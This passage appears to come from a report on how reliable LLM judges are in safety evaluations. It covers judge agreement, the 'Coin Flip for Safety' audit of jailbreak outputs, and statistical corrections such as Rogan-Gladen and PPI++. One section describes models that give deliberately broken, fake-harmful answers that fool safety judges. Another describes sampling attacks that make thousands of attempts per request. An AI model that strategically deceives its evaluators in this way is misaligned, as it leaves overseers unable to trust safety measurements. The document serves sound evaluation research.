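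Other languages may be harder than Chinese. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured agreement among their six judges on GPT-4o mini's answers, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. On requests about violence and similar subjects, alpha for safety was 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. But raw agreement stayed at 90% to 92% in all three languages, so part of the fall in alpha may be due to a change in how common the unsafe label was.

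### Is it the topic or the style?

The same study found a much larger gap between kinds of harm. On requests about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as financial recommendations or hiring, alpha for safety was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, so the judges agreed no more than they would by chance. For violence and similar subjects, alpha was between 0.42 and 0.61. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that language models are unreliable judges of advice and do better on overt harm, although their experiment measures consistency, not accuracy.

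Much of the disagreement could come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice answers unsafe. On the English advice answers, pairs of judges gave the same safety label 74% of the time on average. The average would also be 74% if Haiku had differed from the other five judges on 79% of answers and those five had always agreed. In that case, the disagreement would come from Haiku applying a different rule, that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all, rather than from the judges being confused about advice.

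The answers in this comparison also differ in form as well as topic. GPT-4o mini mostly refused the requests about violence or replied with a standard disclaimer, but it almost never refused to give advice. Refusals look alike and are easy to recognize, so the judges may have agreed about violence largely because they were reading refusals. If so, the study's apparent effect of topic would largely be an effect of style.

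Another experiment kept the topic fixed. GPT-4o mini rewrote each of its 300 English advice answers in ten ways, for example in a more formal or casual tone, with the verdict first or last, or in fewer words. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different versions of the same answer matching safety labels 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85% of the time. The other four judges were consistent about 98% of the time or more, but they gave nearly every answer the same label, so this is weak evidence that style doesn't affect them. The violence answers had too little variety for the same test.

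Some of the label changes in that experiment were not mistakes. Two of the ten versions made the recommendation stronger or more cautious, which can affect how safe advice is. A warning that a credit score is only a rough guess, or that someone should see a professional, may make advice acceptable, but no warning makes working instructions for a weapon less dangerous. A judge that gives weight to warnings could therefore label advice correctly but weapons instructions incorrectly. Judges also need to be consistent. In one case, Gemini called a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings but passed the English original, which also lacked them.

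Human labels provide some evidence that topic matters. In the experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, the 11 judges agreed with people on 66% to 78% of pairs about child sexual abuse material, but on only 47% to 59% of pairs about self-harm. These figures don't isolate the judges' skill. Subject-matter experts labeled the pairs about child sexual abuse material and agreed with each other on 97% of them, so those labels may have been clearer. Also, only 108 pairs concerned self-harm.

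Topic and style may also interact. In the case where added text had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini, Zhou and colleagues found no reversals among 17 answers about malware, but many on topics that models usually answer in prose. Separating the two influences would take an experiment that rewrites answers on several topics in the same set of styles and has people label every version.

Either cause is a problem for someone comparing two models. Every model gets the same requests, but one may fail mostly on malware and another mostly on financial advice, which makes the first model's responses easier to judge.

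### Answers that only sound harmful

Style can also make a harmless answer look harmful. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some models respond to dangerous requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle, deliberate errors that make them useless. None of the judges they tested could reliably tell these answers from actually harmful ones by reading the text. A judge would therefore overcount harm for these models but not for models that simply refuse.

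To see which models tend to use this strategy, Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models harmful requests and told them that they could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once. Each model had to choose between refusing, complying and faking an answer. Many frontier models faked answers, but the results varied widely within families. Grok 3 rarely faked answers, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. Training method, reasoning ability and general tendency to lie didn't explain the pattern. More capable models didn't clearly fake answers more often, but their fakes were more convincing.

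As an invented example, suppose two models each give harmful answers to 5% of requests. The first refuses the other 95%, while the second refuses 75% and gives fake answers, which look harmful but aren't, to 20%. If the judge flags 90% of harmful answers, 90% of fakes and 1% of refusals, it will flag about 5% of the first model's responses and 23% of the second's.

| | Model that refuses | Model that sometimes fakes |
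|---|---|---|
| True rate of harm | 5% | 5% |
| Flags on harmful answers | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Flags on fakes | 0% | 18% |
| Flags on refusals | 0.95% | 0.75% |
| Reported rate | 5.5% | 23.3% |
| Specificity | 99% | 80% |

The second model would look four times as dangerous as the first, and checking the judge on the first model's answers would not reveal the problem.

Nobody yet knows how much this inflates published scores. The choice experiment explicitly required models to give up one of three values, and the fakes shown to the judges came from models instructed to write them. Neither setup measures how often models fake answers in an ordinary test. But fakes could become more common if developers train for them. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) explores training models so that, when their defenses fail, they tend to produce answers of little practical use. In an illustration by Pandey, Jin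 and colleagues (2026), a chatbot's instructions for writing hate mail begin with "find the invisible stamps that only exist on Tuesdays". Four judges labeled the answer harmful, but a human didn't.

Whether a judge is wrong to flag a response that only appears to comply depends partly on the rubric. The HarmBench rubric disregards errors in code, so a program that a model deliberately broke to avoid helping would still count as harmful. It would not count as harmful under a rubric that requires usable content.

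Human raters may also mistake fake harmful answers for real ones. Most people would recognize obvious nonsense, but only a chemist could spot a wrong step in a synthesis. If ordinary raters and the judge both accept fakes as real, their agreement will be high even though both overcount harm. Llama Guard appeared to resist fakes better than the other judges, but Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to miss real harm too.

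Because they lacked expert labels, researchers gave math problems a harmful theme. Checking the answers doesn't require an expert, and a model that solves the plain version of a problem but fails the harmful-sounding one has probably made the mistake on purpose. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. On three open models, the probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of ordinary ones. They worked less well on the math problems and failed on small models. Outside evaluators also can't use them on a closed model unless its developer gives them access to the activations.

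## Judging models under attack: an audit with 6,642 human labels

An attack can change an answer's style, its topic and how often the model says anything harmful, and each of these changes can make a judge less accurate. In March 2026, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues published *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of judges on answers from models under attack. They concluded that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip. One of the judges was the HarmBench classifier, which had matched human labels on 93% of answers in HarmBench's own check and 78% in JailbreakBench's. Much of the difference between those earlier results and the audit's comes from how the audit chose its answers.

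### How the audit worked

Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set and used five methods to put them to four models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. One method sent the plain request many times, and the others altered it. The most important here is a sampling attack, which makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts at a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful.

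This produced far more answers than people could read, and most were refusals. The researchers therefore had a first judge, a version of StrongREJECT, score every answer from 0 to 1, and people labeled only those that scored above 0.5.

The labels ran from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Level 2 was for answers that seem to engage but avoid the request, and level 3 was for partial compliance with caveats or gaps. Answers at level 3 or above counted as harmful. As in the HarmBench rubric, people rated the model's willingness, not its skill. The researchers labeled 2,370 answers themselves and used the labeling company Labelbox for another 4,272. When they reviewed 90 assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels on whether an answer was harmful.

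The paper gives the total as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, but the two groups add up to 6,642. A more important error is that the paper gives the share of harmful answers as 78% of the sample, when the 1,437 harmful answers make up 22%. Nearly four in five of the first judge's flags were wrong according to the human labels.

### Accuracy close to chance

Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) on 2,746 of these answers. This subset had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pairing of model and attack, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time. Three of the four judges had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.

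Moving a judge's cut-off would not have helped much. The researchers calculated AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for random guessing. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Mistakes in the human labels can't explain results this low. If one label in twenty were wrong, a perfect judge would still have scored about 90% on the balanced subset.

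### What happens when a first judge picks the sample

StrongREJECT flagged every answer that people labeled. On the balanced subset, its accuracy would therefore be exactly 50%, since it was right about all the harmful answers and wrong about all the harmless ones. This would be true even if it had been right about 99% of the answers before the selection. Any judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would also score 50%, so a score near 50% on this test can mean that a judge is guessing or that it makes the same mistakes as StrongREJECT.

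An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 answers, of which 400 are harmful. The first judge flags 300 of the harmful answers and 1,060 harmless ones, so 22% of its flags are correct, as in the audit. A second judge flags 80% of the harmful answers. It also flags 70% of the harmless answers that the first judge flagged, but only 2% of the other harmless answers.

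| Second judge | All 10,000 answers | 300 harmful and 300 harmless answers that the first judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The second judge looks almost useless in the selected sample because the sample leaves out the 8,540 harmless answers that it handles well. AUROC is also lower because the only harmless answers left are ones that a judge rated harmful.

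The selection could also have inflated the four judges' measured sensitivity, because the labelers never saw the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. Many of those answers are probably subtle ones that other judges would miss too.

Schwinn and colleagues chose their sample this way because labeling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget on answers nobody disputes. The sample is also suited to testing whether a second judge can separate a first judge's correct flags from its false alarms, which these four judges mostly couldn't do. But it can't show that judges are close to chance on everything a model writes under attack.

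### The same judges on unselected answers

Nobody seems to have repeated the audit without the first judge. Papers such as *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) cite it as evidence that a judge can fail on answers unlike those it was originally checked on. That is weaker than the audit's headline claim, which can be tested using other studies with human labels.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) labeled all 1,040 answers that two older Llama models gave under one attack and found only 48 harmful. Two of their automated judges also appear in the coin-flip audit.

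| | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: flagged / missed | 27 / 21 | 45 / 3 |
| Harmless answers: flagged / passed | 6 / 986 | 20 / 972 |
| Percent agreement | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Reported rate (base rate 4.6%) | 3.2% | 6.3% |

The high percent agreement means little when 95% of answers are harmless, but balanced accuracy is also well above 0.5 for both judges. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated methods, which disagreed with one another on only 112 answers. The published counts imply that, measured against the human labels, which all came from one person, the HarmBench classifier was right on about 77% to 82% of those 112 answers and Llama Guard 3 on about 80% to 86%. Both judges are therefore more than ten points less accurate on the disputed answers than on the full set, but still better than chance.

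Judges also stay above chance when refusals are removed. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave under eight attacks. None was a refusal, and 22% were harmful, the same share as in the coin-flip audit. The judge that used JailbreakBench's prompt was one of the weaker ones. Its published scores imply that it flagged 55 of the 73 harmful answers and 30 of the 257 harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

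That judge ran on a newer model than the four in the audit, which may explain part of its better result. But the HarmBench classifier hasn't changed, and Mu found that it agreed with people on 88.3% of another 400 answers, which cover five attacks and include refusals. So the near-chance scores in the audit probably come mostly from testing judges on answers that had already fooled a similar judge.

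### Which answers are hard to judge

Schwinn and colleagues also found that no attack was hardest to judge for every model. Answers to plain requests were among the hardest to judge from Llama 3.1 8B but easier from Gemma 3 27B. The balanced subset has about 137 answers for each of the 20 pairings, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly eight points. The gap between 45% and 58% is only suggestive by itself, especially since it is one of many possible comparisons.

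The unselected answers support the same conclusion. The figures from Wan and colleagues imply that the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 harmful answers from Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 from Llama 3. The attack was the same for both models, and the difference is hard to attribute to chance. Of the 16 Llama 3 answers the classifier missed, 14 responded to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

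Newer judges can also disagree on particular models. Song and colleagues scored the same attacks with Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and the success rates from the two judges differed by about 30 percentage points on two small models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen.

Agreement among judges also varies with the type of attack. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven judges labeled answers from models under attack, and their Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was low, at about 0.23. It was only 0.095 for attacks that break a harmful request into smaller pieces, though some of that drop could reflect a different base rate.

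### The attack that fell from first to last

Researchers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. As in the mental-health study, each extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would have a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm across 1,000 harmless answers. Across 10,000, a false alarm would be almost certain.

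Repeated attempts also produce some answers that are really harmful, so how much they inflate the success count depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. A keyword rule counted all 50 requests as successes, while a Qwen3 judge using StrongREJECT's criteria counted 25. One of the researchers informally checked the answers and found that about 21 requests had produced something harmful.

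To remove false alarms from the success rates, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

In the audit's main illustration, the sampling attack had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. A reversal like this doesn't require extreme numbers. If one attack has a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 20%, and another has a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 50%, their corrected rates are 18% and 30%.

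The correction understates the success of an attack that produces several flagged answers for the same request, because the attack works if even one of them is harmful. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, the chance of real success would be 71% with five flags and 92% with ten. The sampling attack therefore ranks last when each attack is credited with a single flagged answer, but its rank could change if researchers counted more.

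Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is truly harmful. But if a judge misreads a particular request in the same way every time, all the flags may come from the same mistake.

A success rate after thousands of attempts also measures something different from a success rate after one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. Correcting the judge's errors addresses only accuracy.

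Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat over the course of an attack. Schwinn and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks break down a model's refusals without making its answers more harmful. They acknowledge that their selection contributes to this pattern, because it removed most of the refusals from the early stages.

### What a precision correction leaves out

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back any harm that the judge missed. For a rate based on single answers, this follows from the definitions:

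reported rate × precision = sensitivity × base rate

The corrected rate equals the true rate only if sensitivity is 100%. Otherwise it is too low. For example, a judge that catches half the harm would give half the true rate, even with perfect precision.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) shows the difference by comparing two judges on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set. The rates in the table follow from the published precision and sensitivity.

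| | HarmBench classifier | Qwen2.5 7B with a short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 83.5% | 94.0% |
| Sensitivity | 97.4% | 17.4% |
| Reported rate | 52.9% | 8.4% |
| Corrected rate | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| Base rate | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses very little on these answers. For Qwen2.5, the rate is already far too low, and the correction lowers it slightly further. Gao recommends the correction but notes that it doesn't fix missed harm. Qwen2.5's low sensitivity may partly reflect the prompt, which Gao didn't tune.

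The coin-flip audit can't show which of these cases it resembles, because people saw none of the answers that StrongREJECT passed as safe. If StrongREJECT missed more harm under some attacks than others, even the corrected ranking could be wrong. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses the same correction for new attacks and acknowledges that the correction leaves out harmful answers that score below the judge's threshold.

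Missed harm can be a larger problem than false flags. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had people label both flagged and unflagged answers. Their judge agreed with people 89.0% of the time, wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. These figures imply that about 96% of the flags in the sample were right, so checking only flagged answers would have made the judge look very accurate.

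In positive-unlabeled data, some positive cases are labeled and all other cases, positive or negative, are unlabeled. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to automated judges and treats the unlabeled answers as a mixture of good and bad. A precision correction, by contrast, effectively assumes that every answer the judge passed is harmless.

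Researchers can check passed answers without labeling thousands of refusals. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) had an annotator label 250 answers from every range of judge scores, with extra answers close to the cut-off. The annotator and the judge agreed on only 80% of this deliberately hard sample. But when each range was weighted by its true share of the answers, switching to human labels changed the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points and didn't reverse any of the main comparisons. Labels from both sides of the cut-off also allow a correction that uses both of the judge's error rates.

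### When judges agree and are still wrong

A panel of judges seems like an obvious remedy for one judge's mistakes, but it didn't help in the coin-flip audit. Even the average of several judges' scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings. Schwinn and colleagues also calculated an agreement score for each answer:

agreement score = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that flag the answer. With four judges, the score is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 but the judges consistently disagreed with the human labels.

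The selection of answers matters here too, because agreement is a better sign of correctness when the sample includes easy answers. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight methods gave the same verdict on 928 answers, and the counts imply that at least 921 of those verdicts matched the human label. But nearly all of those answers were judged harmless. The methods unanimously called only ten answers harmful, and they were wrong about between one and four of them. Unanimity is therefore good evidence that an answer is harmless, but weaker evidence that an attack has succeeded.

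Schwinn and colleagues also tested whether the judges make the same mistakes. For each of the four judges, they measured accuracy on the answers that the other three had gotten wrong. Three of the four were right on only 17% to 30% of those answers, far below their overall accuracy. If the judges' errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same.

The judges could have produced most of this pattern by all being too strict in the same way, even if they did not misread those answers for the same reason. Suppose four judges each catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 80% of harmless ones, with independent errors within each group. Each would be right on 55% of a balanced sample, but on only 20% of the answers the other three got wrong, because nearly all of those answers would be harmless.

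A majority vote wouldn't fix the problem in either case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that panels add little when the judges' errors are highly correlated. *Do Encoders Suffice?* labels each answer by a majority vote of its seven judges, so any mistake that most of them share ends up in the reference labels.

### The two datasets from the audit

Schwinn and colleagues released two datasets. One of them, ReliableBench, contains the 41 requests, out of 100, on which the judges were most accurate. They report that this selection raises average accuracy to 70%, but they give the starting point as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

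The 70% is probably too high for new answers, because the researchers used the same human labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. The easier requests also cover a narrower range of harm. A developer could improve a model's score on these 41 requests without making it safer on the 59 that are harder to judge.

JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges labeled correctly. If the judges' errors had been independent, the balanced subset would have contained about 590 to 740 such answers, depending on which of the two starting accuracies is right. The excess is further evidence that judges tend to fail on the same answers.

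The dataset is useful for checking whether a new judge repeats those mistakes, but it can't show that the new judge is better overall. The original four judges can't average more than 25% on it, because the researchers chose the answers that they got wrong. A new judge that guessed at random would score about 50%.

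## Comparing two models when the judge errs differently on each

*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies a success rate by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but leaves out the harm that the judge missed. Two statistical methods correct for both kinds of error. Each needs a calibration set of answers labeled by both people and the judge. Both methods can work well for a single model, but a comparison between two models can be badly wrong if the calibration answers come from only one of them.

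### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the older method in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It runs the formula for the reported rate backwards:

estimated true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top of the fraction is the reported rate minus the judge's false-alarm rate, and the bottom is Youden's J.

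The example judge, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, reported a rate of 33.2% for Model B. Subtracting the 2% false-alarm rate leaves 31.2%, and dividing by J (0.78) gives 40%, the true rate. For Model A, the same steps reduce the reported 3.56% to 1.56% and then give 2%, which is also the true rate. The same pair of error rates corrects the reported rates for both models, even though Model B is harmful 20 times as often.

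In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates, and small mistakes in those estimates can greatly change the corrected rate. Suppose the calibration set contains 100 harmless answers, of which the judge should flag about two. If it flagged four, the estimated specificity would be 0.96 and Model A's corrected rate would be −0.6%. If it flagged none, the corrected rate would be 4.5%, more than twice the true rate.

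For a safe model, the result depends almost entirely on specificity, so most of the calibration labels should go to harmless answers. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for splitting the labels. For this judge, the rule gives about nine harmless answers for every harmful one on Model A, but more harmful answers than harmless ones on Model B.

### Prediction-powered inference

The newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. People label a random sample of the model's answers, and the judge labels both the sample and all the other answers. If the judge flags more answers in the sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contains more harm than usual, so the estimate moves down. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that controls how far it moves:

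estimated true rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 200 of Model B's 10,000 answers and find 88 harmful, or 44%. The judge flags 75 of the same 200 (37.5%) but 33.1% of the other 9,800. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 44% + 0.8 × (33.1% − 37.5%) = 40.5%, close to the true 40%.

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the labeled answers to estimate the best value, which is about 0.8 in this example. If the judge is little better than guessing, λ moves toward zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In that case, Rogan-Gladen divides by a J close to zero, which magnifies every error.

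The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for the example judge if people label 200 random answers from each model.

| | Human labels only | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (true rate 2%) | ±1.9 points | ±2.7 points | ±1.6 points |
| Model B (true rate 40%) | ±6.8 points | ±5.0 points | ±4.0 points |

For Model A, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the correction is more precise than human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. Many models give harmful responses less than 17% of the time on ordinary safety tests.

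Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the original version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots, with labels for a tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. This was a hard test because there were fewer than 50 labels per pair of chatbots and the judges were weak, with estimated Js between 0.14 and 0.46.

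### When one calibration set can serve two models

Rogan-Gladen has the advantage of assuming only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration answers as on the answers being scored. If they are the same for every model, researchers can label one calibration set and reuse it, even if the models' base rates differ.

PPI++ needs a random sample of labeled answers from each model, because its adjustment depends on how often that model gives harmful answers. The example judge undercounts harm on Model B by 6.8 points. Adding 6.8 points to Model A's reported rate would give 10.4%, five times the true rate. Fiedler shows that adapting PPI++ to share one calibration set across models turns it into Rogan-Gladen.

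When two models share a calibration set, correcting the gap between them just means dividing it by J:

corrected gap = reported gap / J

As long as J is positive, the correction can widen the reported gap but never reverse it. If the judge ranked the models in the wrong order, the correction makes the error larger.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the two parts of the reported gap. One part is J times the true gap. The other, which we can call the bias, comes from the judge having different error rates on the two models. Dividing by J restores the true gap but also enlarges the bias:

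corrected gap = true gap + bias / J

If two models are nearly tied, almost all of the error in the reported gap is bias, so the correction is likely to make the comparison worse.

### The biology questions that reversed a comparison

Fiedler's May 2026 study shows how large this error can be, though it concerns correctness rather than safety. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which has an answer key, so each model's true accuracy is known. The judge read a model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right choice. Sensitivity here is the share of correct answers the judge accepted, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejected.

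A third of the questions formed the calibration set. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only Qwen's calibration answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one whose answers nobody had labeled yet. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge. The estimates are medians from repeated resampling, so the gaps don't always equal the differences between the columns.

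| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 | |
| Judge's specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 | |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |
| PPI++ | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

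Gemma was the better model, but its raw score was almost 13 points lower than Qwen's because the judge accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers and rejected a quarter of Gemma's. The shared correction used the same judge error rates for both models, which cut Gemma's estimated accuracy to 24%, less than a third of the true figure. With this correction, the 95% interval for the gap between the models ran from −49 to −19 points, which would have looked like strong evidence that Qwen was better.

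Separate calibration removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, because Gemma's J was close to zero. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate of the gap was three times too large, and its interval (6 to 24 points) just missed the true value.

The overestimate was probably bad luck in how the questions were split. When the judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels, for which the answer key stands in here. The published figures imply that Gemma led by about 13 points on the calibration questions, much more than on the test questions. Doubling the number of calibration labels gave a similar gap, +14.2 points, with a narrower interval that also missed the true value.

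The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same mistake. Its raw gap was −11.5 points and its shared correction −21.8, so it was harsher on a model from its own family. Both judges accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, which suggests that something about the answers caused the problem. The judges could see only the reasoning, and Gemma 3 may have left some of it out, but Fiedler doesn't test this.

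### Milder cases, and what the difference in J misses

The shared correction also did worse than the raw scores on Fiedler's other three subjects when Mistral Large was the judge. All gaps are in percentage points. The shared correction and PPI++ used the same number of labels.

| Subject | J on Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw gap | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
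| Law | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

On mathematics, the two models were practically tied, but both the raw scores and the shared correction showed Qwen ahead with apparent confidence. The PPI++ estimate of the mathematics gap was less than a point from zero, and the PPI++ interval contained the true gap in all three subjects. On law, the raw gap was almost exactly right, but only because the judge overrated both models by similar amounts.

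Fiedler recommends that researchers report the difference in J between the two models, with a confidence interval, before using one calibration set for both. On biology, the interval ran from −0.46 to −0.13, which would have been a clear warning. On the other three subjects, the interval included zero but the shared correction still failed, so Fiedler treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set.

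A judge can have the same J on two models but different error rates. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.98 on one model's answers, and 0.98 and 0.80 on another's. J is 0.78 for both. If 10% of each model's answers are harmful, the judge will label 9.8% of the first model's answers harmful and 27.8% of the second's. Engineering shows a smaller version of this. Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma than on Qwen, a statistically clear difference, but its sensitivity was about 5 points higher, which partly offset the lower specificity in J. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore a better check than comparing J alone.

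Li found similar problems with coding agents, where software tests show whether each agent solved its task. Three judges compared 20 pairs of agent versions on 250 tasks. The raw comparisons were off by an average of 3.8 points, and correcting them with the judges' error rates on the older version raised the average error to 19.5 points. Some of this increase is sampling noise, because dividing by a small J magnifies noise even if the judge has the same error rates on both versions. In about a quarter of the resamples, the correction failed completely because at least one estimated J was zero or negative.

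### The same mistake with safety labels

There is less evidence from safety tests, but the labels Wan and colleagues collected allow a small check. Under one attack, their annotator found that Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests and Llama 3 to 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier flagged answers to 4.4% of requests for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, which made Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% and 7.7%, which made it look more dangerous. Most of the moderation tool's false alarms on Llama 3 were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

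The published counts imply that the HarmBench classifier's J was 0.76 on Llama 2 and 0.38 on Llama 3. Correcting both models' results with the Llama 2 error rates would lower Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 1.9% to 0.9%, even further from the annotator's 5.0%. The gap between the two models would grow from 2.5 points to 3.3, still in the wrong direction. With so few harmful answers, these figures illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

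### A prompt comparison that nearly disappeared

The same problem can arise when a study compares one model under different prompts, as many do. In October 2026, Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then sent follow-up prompts, some neutral and some pressing the models to answer. An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. It used fixed rules and passed unclear cases to a language model.

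The scorer had a high F1, 0.916, on a balanced sample of 288 responses. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) to 33.3% (7 of 21) across six prompt conditions. Crayton's test of whether the rates differed gave a p-value of 0.105, so the spread could be chance.

A second check is stronger because it compared the same models' responses to the same questions. On 300 matched cases, the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. With the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, and its interval included zero. The scorer therefore overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% interval, 1.3 to 12.8).

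Two other comparisons kept their direction. The difference in one fell from 11.3 points to 7.0, and the other barely changed. An error that depends on the prompt can therefore badly distort one comparison and have little effect on another in the same study.

The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, not from people. Labels from a second model, MiniMax M3, also gave a 2.3-point difference, and the two sets of labels differed on fewer than 5% of the 1,200 responses. This makes the result less dependent on one model's quirks, but both models could make the same mistakes. Changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point difference would be enough to erase it.

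Crayton also applied the Rogan-Gladen correction, with separate error rates for each prompt, to the difference that had fallen from 11.3 points to 7.0. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to be useful because there were only 48 calibration responses per prompt.

### Why a judge that flags nothing can't be corrected

The Rogan-Gladen correction works only if the reported rate rises with the true rate. For a judge that never flags anything, the reported rate, the false-alarm rate and J are all zero, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. The judge would report 0% whether a model was perfectly safe or always harmful.

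In a real example from the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ordering agent's release gate flagged nothing despite 23 confirmed defects. Even if the gate had 20% sensitivity, the correction would give a rate of 0% with perfect specificity and −5% with 99% specificity.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reported rate of zero can't put a limit on the true rate. That holds for a gate that can't detect the defects at all, as seems to have been the case here. But if a judge were known to catch 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would suggest a reported rate below about 3% and a true rate below about 15%.

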